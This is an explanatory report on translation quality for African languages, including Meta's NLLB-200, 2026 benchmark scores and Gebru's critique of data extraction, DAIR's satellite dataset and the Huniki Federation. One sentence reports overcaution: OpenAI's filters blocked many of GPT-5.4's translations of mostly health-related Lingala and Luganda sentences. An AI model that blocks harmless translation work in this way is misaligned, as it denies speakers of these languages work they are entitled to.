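On the 101-language test, the finished model averaged 24.0 on a variant of BLEU, against 16.7 for the best earlier system, which is the 44% improvement that Meta reports. That improvement does not by itself make the translations good. Meta also asked people to rate 55 of the roughly 40,000 translation directions on a five-point scale, counting scores above 4 as high quality. The average was 4.26, but only 38 of the 55 directions scored above 4, so "high-quality results" did not describe every language tested, even by Meta's own standard.

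Researchers who work on small languages often start from a large multilingual model. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes compact translation models for African languages, including Amharic, based on NLLB-200. In *Low-Resource English—Tigrinya MT*, Teklehaymanot, Gidey and Nejdl (2025) adapted the multilingual model MarianMT with Tigrinya data that Meta had mined, and report that its BLEU score rose from 17.6 to 25.4. The gain is doubtful, because in another of their tables the adapted model scores slightly lower than the original from English into Tigrinya, 18 against 19.

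Taguchi and colleagues give a clearer example from Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. A version of NLLB-200 scored 13.95 on Meta's test when translating into English, but 2.29 on folktales and oral histories. After further training on such stories and on dictionary examples, it scored 12.95 on stories it had not seen, but its score on Meta's test fell to 5.41. Building for a particular use, as Gebru advises, worked here, and the researchers did it by adapting Meta's model.

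### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent comparison comes from Bansal and colleagues, who ran 2,100 sentences, mostly about the COVID-19 pandemic, through commercial services in May and June 2026. These are some of the chrF++ scores.

| System | English to Amharic | Amharic to English | Ethiopian Tigrinya to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 35.78 | 60.98 | 53.70 |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.84 | 57.54 | 51.17 |
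| GPT-5.4 | 31.47 | 60.71 | 56.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.62 | 61.11 | 56.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.60 | 56.14 | 47.83 |

General models have caught up quickly at translating into English. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT beat NLLB-200 on only 6% of low-resource languages. Three years later, GPT-5.4 and Gemini translated Ethiopian Tigrinya into English better than either specialised service.

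Translation into African languages is still much worse. Bansal and colleagues call a system usable if it scores at least 45 on chrF++ and 30 on BLEU, and no system reached this for Amharic or Tigrinya. Google did best into Tigrinya, which the researchers did not count among the languages Gemini or Claude could write. An aid agency can therefore often understand a message from a Tigrinya speaker but cannot rely on the same software to reply. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a similar gap in older models, which sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but did worst at translating into African languages.

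The exact cut-off may not be reliable. In the Ge'ez script, one wrong vowel makes the whole character wrong, so it lowers the chrF++ score more than it would in the Latin alphabet. Bansal and colleagues checked their thresholds with human readers, but only for translation into English. Those readers found Gemini's translations from Eritrean Tigrinya good enough to use, although the translations' automatic scores were borderline.

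The test also understates what general models can do. The Gemini and Claude models were light versions, the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. But the test sentences have been public since 2020, so any of the systems may have trained on them. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026) avoids that problem by asking models to write out 100 new examples of numbers, dates and times in words. Six leading models did poorly on most categories, and GPT-5 Mini got almost everything wrong.

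Some failures came from content filters rather than the model itself. OpenAI's filters blocked 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala and 18% of those from Luganda, though the sentences were mostly health information. Specialised services also had problems. Google's score for translation from Somali into English fell from 57.53 in 2023 to 37.13 in 2025, then recovered to 59.39 in 2026.

*The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that a model trained further on African languages beat Google Translate on Twi, scoring 46.80 on chrF++ against 31.48. The model covers dozens of languages, so its result supports specialising in a region more than building one tool per language. The scores also depend on FLORES-200, whose "Twi" set is in the Akuapem dialect, so a system that writes Asante Twi would lose points for its dialect alone.

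Moore and colleagues tested 19 general models on 43 Ghanaian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average BLEU score, 24.60, but no model was both good and consistent across the languages. All the test sentences came from the Bible, which the models may have seen in training. Siwu, which has relatively few speakers, scored higher than Twi. Azunre is one of the authors, and several of them work at Khaya, but they did not test Khaya's translator. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of that translator with the current general models.

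## What does Gebru mean by data extraction from Africa, and what would she build instead?

Data extraction means taking data or data work from a community while the ownership, pay and profit go mostly elsewhere. Gebru sees it in what companies do with African language data, in the work of people who label data or review posts for those companies, and in the careers of African researchers. No single remedy covers all three, since a licence that protects a set of recordings does not raise a content moderator's low pay.

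### Language, labour and credit

Gebru told the AI Now Institute that people at OpenAI and elsewhere had urged small language companies to stop competing and supply data instead, "for which we're going to pay you peanuts". "Peanuts" is presumably her word, and she gave no prices. She objects that the buyer can then sell the language back to its speakers as a service.

Companies can sometimes get data without buying anything. Paul Azunre, who founded Khaya and Ghana NLP, says in *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta built NLLB-200 partly on open Twi datasets his group had released. He mentions this with some pride, as a sign that Ghanaians had opened the field. If Meta kept to the terms of the release, it did nothing wrong, but Ghana NLP had still helped a much larger competitor.

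Gebru's complaint about labour is that workers have low pay and little power. In a 2022 lecture that Stanford HAI reported, she described about 200 people in an office building outside Nairobi who reviewed violent videos for Meta through a subcontractor. Some earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and many suffered mental trauma. In the Mail & Guardian's *Timnit Gebru and the fight to make artificial intelligence work for Africa* (2022), she said that some data labellers live in refugee camps and "don't have any sort of agency". Her points about the trauma and about refugees, who can hardly bargain or leave, would stand even if, as a defender of outsourcing could argue, the work pays better than other jobs nearby.

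She also objects to the way researchers treat local experts. Her example is Meron Estifanos, a DAIR fellow who has spent her career helping refugees in the Sinai. Gebru said a researcher would typically "come in, extract her knowledge" and publish papers without her. *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age* (Radiya-Dixit, 2024) cites a survey, not specific to Africa, in which only 33% of researchers on languages with little or moderate data consistently received credit for their work on datasets or models. Experts who want a career of their own often have to emigrate, which is why DAIR pays its fellows to stay where they are.

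### What the war in Tigray changed

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government and its Eritrean allies fought the forces of Tigray. Gebru had read about Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, but she told Navaroli that she had "never really cared about social media" until she saw harmful posts in her own language, Tigrinya. When she reported them, she met the attitude that Tigrinya speakers were too few and brought in too little advertising money to matter. To study the posts, she and her colleagues needed software that could process Tigrinya, so they began to work on language technology.

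The Mail & Guardian describes how its partner newspaper, The Continent, investigated leaked Facebook documents. Facebook staff had flagged a network of accounts that called for a massacre in a particular village. The company took no action, and a massacre followed. This is strong evidence that Facebook ignored a warning, but it does not prove that removing the accounts would have prevented the massacre.

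Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. Gebru, who calls the war a genocide, told Navaroli that it had killed over a million of Tigray's seven million people. The MacArthur Foundation says more than 600,000 civilians died but gives no source. In January 2023, Olusegun Obasanjo, the African Union's envoy, estimated about 600,000 deaths, without limiting the figure to civilians. Researchers at Ghent University at one point estimated 300,000 to 600,000 civilian deaths, including those from hunger and lack of medical care. Gebru's figure is well above the others, but even the lowest estimate makes the war one of the deadliest of this century.

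The war also shows a tension between her complaints. Better moderation in Tigrinya would need more people to read violent posts, the job she deplores in Nairobi, so she must object to the pay and conditions, not the job itself. Software that can process Tigrinya can also help a government monitor people who speak it. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which funds language data, told the AI Now Institute that digitizing languages in general carries this risk.

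### Paying researchers where they live

Gebru's first answer was to bring more Black researchers into the field. She told the Mail & Guardian that at conferences of 5,000 or 6,000 people, she would see one or two who were Black. In 2017 she co-founded Black in AI, which works to increase the number and influence of Black people in AI. She is also treasurer of AddisCoder, a charity that teaches programming and algorithms to Ethiopian secondary school students, according to her July 2026 interview with Scientific American.

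Neither organisation by itself gives a graduate a reason to stay in Africa. DAIR tries to, but on a small scale. In June 2022 it had seven people in four countries. Gebru says fellows should get the pay they need and have their own names on the work.

Local researchers may also ask different questions. DAIR and Whose Knowledge?, a group that studies whose knowledge appears online, set out to help people write Wikipedia articles in smaller languages. Some editors said they lacked even keyboards and spell checkers. The researchers then began to doubt whether a written encyclopedia suited cultures that pass on history orally. Gebru told Navaroli that they were now considering an archive that people could edit by talking.

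### Mapping what apartheid left behind

DAIR's satellite study of South Africa addresses a gap in the census, which puts townships and wealthy suburbs into one category, "formal residential". Officials who use the census to allocate money therefore cannot tell them apart. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the apartheid government forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of urban areas and into townships of small plots on the outskirts. Parliament repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but much of this settlement pattern remains.

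Raesetje Sefala leads the work from Johannesburg and comes from a township herself. In the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru contrasted this with researchers "swooping in" to study somebody else's community.

Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, collected 6,768 satellite images from 2006 to 2017 and labelled the 550 from 2011, the year of the census map. To find the townships, they listed 1,655 places that the census classed as "formal residential" and recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in South Africa's nine provinces. Every student went through the whole list, often asking relatives about places they were unsure of. A place counted as a township if three students said it was one, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another source confirmed it. The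 students had to remember what each place was like in 2011, and any township they missed stayed in the data as a suburb.

The researchers then separated buildings from empty land. The state electricity company had mapped 12.5 million buildings as points. The researchers widened each point into a circle large enough to cover an average suburban house and yard, and gave the circle the label of the area it was in. They labeled everything outside the circles as background.

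They used a program that assigns a class to every pixel to find faults in the data. An early version, trained before they added the buildings, got 61% of pixels right. But farmland made up 57% of the training pixels, so a program that always answered "farm" could have done nearly as well. The team therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct answers and pₑ is the share that chance would produce. A perfect program scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. The early version scored 0.0151, which means chance alone would have given about 60% correct answers. Sefala's thesis, *Using satellite images and computer vision*, reports a model trained with the building data that had a lower accuracy, 57.45%, but a kappa of 0.4326. That model had learned much more, since chance would have given only about 25% correct answers, but it still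 got more than four in ten wrong.

The published dataset has fewer classes. Sefala explains in *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Dataset* that it combines suburbs, smallholdings and farms into a wealthy class, and townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters into a non-wealthy class. A farm is therefore labelled wealthy even if poor labourers live on it.

The team found that over 70% of South Africa's land was vacant and that townships had much less land than suburbs, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). "Vacant" in this dataset means land without buildings, including fields and desert, so the figure doesn't show how much land is available for housing. The campaign group Ndifuna Ukwazi made a more direct case in Cape Town by mapping 2,700 vacant or underused plots over five years.

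In January 2024 DAIR shared its data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a policy institute that was advising the government on budgets for HIV treatment. It is not yet publicly known whether any township received more money as a result.

Sefala and colleagues contrast their small budget with the $1.3 million that an American group spent on mapping the Chesapeake Bay watershed, an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. The comparison is somewhat generous to them, because South African public bodies had already mapped the land use and the buildings. The project also depended on the industry that Gebru wants to escape. On the conference poster, Mfupe, Klein and colleagues thank Google for a research award and computing credits, and they also thank South African state funders and the chip maker Nvidia. One of the researchers, Nyalleng Moorosi, worked at Google at the time.

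DAIR gives the data free to people who request it for non-commercial use, and residents can report wrong labels on a public map. The researchers restricted access because others could use such data to watch poor neighbourhoods or deny them credit.

### Te Hiku's refusal, and what a licence can do

Gebru's model for controlling language data is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collects recordings to help revive the Māori language. When an American company asked to license the recordings, Te Hiku refused, because everything it does has to serve Māori first. As Gebru recounts it, Te Hiku replied that English speakers had beaten the language out of Māori grandparents, and "now you want to sell it to us as a service".

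Copyright gives such a refusal legal force, because whoever holds the copyright in a set of recordings can forbid most copying of them. A licence permits copying under certain conditions, for example that users build only tools that benefit Māori. The owner can sue a company that copies the recordings outside those conditions. The owner can also make each user sign a contract before receiving the files.

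But copyright covers particular recordings, not the language. The American company could pay other Māori speakers to make new recordings, or take speech from the web and argue that the law permits training on it. An owner may never find out that a model was trained on its files, and few small broadcasters can afford a lawsuit abroad. An owner is safer keeping the files on its own computers and selling only the finished transcription or translation.

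Many African datasets instead have licences like CC0, under which the owner gives up all rights that the law allows. At a session summarized in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, African experts discussed how such licences can unintentionally enable extraction. One speaker, Melissa Omino, presented the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence as an alternative and argued that communities need ownership, not only a chance to consent.

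Tighter licences also slow research. A student training one model on ten languages might need ten permissions with conflicting conditions, and anyone checking the result would need them too. If Ghana NLP had kept its Twi data closed, both Meta and students in Accra would have had less to work with. Radiya-Dixit describes a compromise from Indonesia, where the NusaCrowd project brought datasets together without copying or storing them, so the contributors kept control.

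A community may also disagree about whether to share its language at all. Chair has seen young people who wanted to record theirs, to feel closer to their families, while elders said "absolutely not". Her colleagues often ask who owns a language and who can give permission. "I don't have the answer," she said. She suggests involving state-recognized language councils and respecting a community that refuses. A state council would be a poor judge for Tigrinya, because its speakers live in both Eritrea and Tigray, which were on opposite sides of the war, and Ethiopia's government was fighting Tigray.

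### Who owns the data that large companies pay for?

Recent projects funded by large companies address part of Gebru's complaint. One is WAXAL, a collection of speech in African languages that Google released in February 2026. *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) reports about 1,846 hours of transcribed speech and 565 hours of recordings for synthetic voices, in 27 languages. African universities and other organisations, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, collected the data with Google's money and technical help. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, these partners "retain ownership of the data they collected".

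The partners own the data but cannot choose who uses it, because they released it under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it if they give credit. Google can therefore train commercial products on the recordings without asking again. A startup in Kampala can do the same, but the company with more computers will probably gain more. The recordings also belong to the institutions that made them rather than to the people who spoke. This falls short of Te Hiku's standard, but it is very different from scraping, because the partners had funding, led the collection and received credit.

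LINGUA Africa, a 2026 grant programme from Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and Chair's Masakhane African Languages Hub, is closer to what Gebru wants. The hub received more than 800 applications. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winners, 21 of them based in African countries. Many of their projects are well-scoped, such as a tool to help women and girls in Malawi access justice and a collection of speech about maternal and child health in five languages. Microsoft stresses open datasets but doesn't say who will own them.

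Chair is wary of such money even though her hub works with it. She says companies took little interest in African languages five years ago but now see a market, so people should "follow the money". Her hub made another call for data in 50 languages in January 2026, with backing from Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' aid bodies, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

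### The Huniki Federation

Gebru's alternative is the Huniki Federation, an alliance of small language-technology organisations. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* shows the logos of Khaya, Lesan, Algorine, Ghana NLP, the South African company Lelapa and DAIR. The members share data and resources but remain independent. Huniki requires them to source data ethically. Lesan, for example, pays speakers for their knowledge of dialects.

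Huniki plans to give customers one supplier for many languages. A customer could use a single interface to send Twi to Khaya and Amharic to Lesan, without dealing with either directly. Translating Twi into Amharic would be harder, because no member is known to specialise in that pair. The text would probably have to pass through English, and the second program would repeat any mistakes the first one made.

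DAIR is also building a small data centre so that it and its partners need not rent computers from Amazon or Google. Te Hiku, which built its own, was again the inspiration. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that a one-time investment of $400,000 would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. On those figures the machines would pay for themselves in about ten weeks, but only if they ran all the time and cost nothing to run. A fuller calculation is

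payback time in years = purchase price / (share of time in use × yearly cloud bill − yearly running costs)

Suppose the machines are busy 20% of the time, and power, repairs and staff cost $100,000 a year. The payback time is then 400,000 / (400,000 − 100,000) years, or 16 months. At 5% use, the machines would never pay for themselves. It therefore makes sense for several organisations to share them, because one can train a model while another has nothing to run. Gebru did not give the hardware or cloud prices behind her estimate, and cloud companies offer discounts for long commitments, so the real saving may be smaller.

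Her figures also help show how much computing the large companies' gifts would buy. LINGUA Africa offers grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). By Gebru's estimate, $400,000 in credits would rent the equivalent of DAIR's machines for about ten weeks of constant use, while DAIR owns its machines and can keep using them after that.

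They would cost the equivalent of nearly a fifth of the $2.25 million that the MacArthur Foundation has given DAIR since 2023. The foundation's grants are for general costs, so DAIR has some freedom in how it spends them. Gebru told Scientific American that science should not depend on corporations or the military, and this money comes from neither. But DAIR wants to spread power more widely, and the grants leave it dependent on decisions made at the foundation's headquarters in Chicago.

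Huniki has so far delivered less than its slogan, "Outperform the mega-models", promises. In January 2026 its website offered translation, speech recognition, synthetic voices, testing and custom models, with a contact line for companies, but listed no customers or prices. DAIR still describes the shared interface and data centre in the future tense, and the MacArthur Foundation says the federation is finalising its membership rules. The members have working products, but they would have most of them without Huniki.

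Although Gebru wants each company to serve only a few languages, some members are expanding. Lelapa is preparing to take its technology outside Africa, as Whitehead reports in *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (2026). Khaya offers more than 30 languages, and Tech Labari's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages* credits Azunre's team with systems for Kikuyu, spoken across the continent in Kenya.
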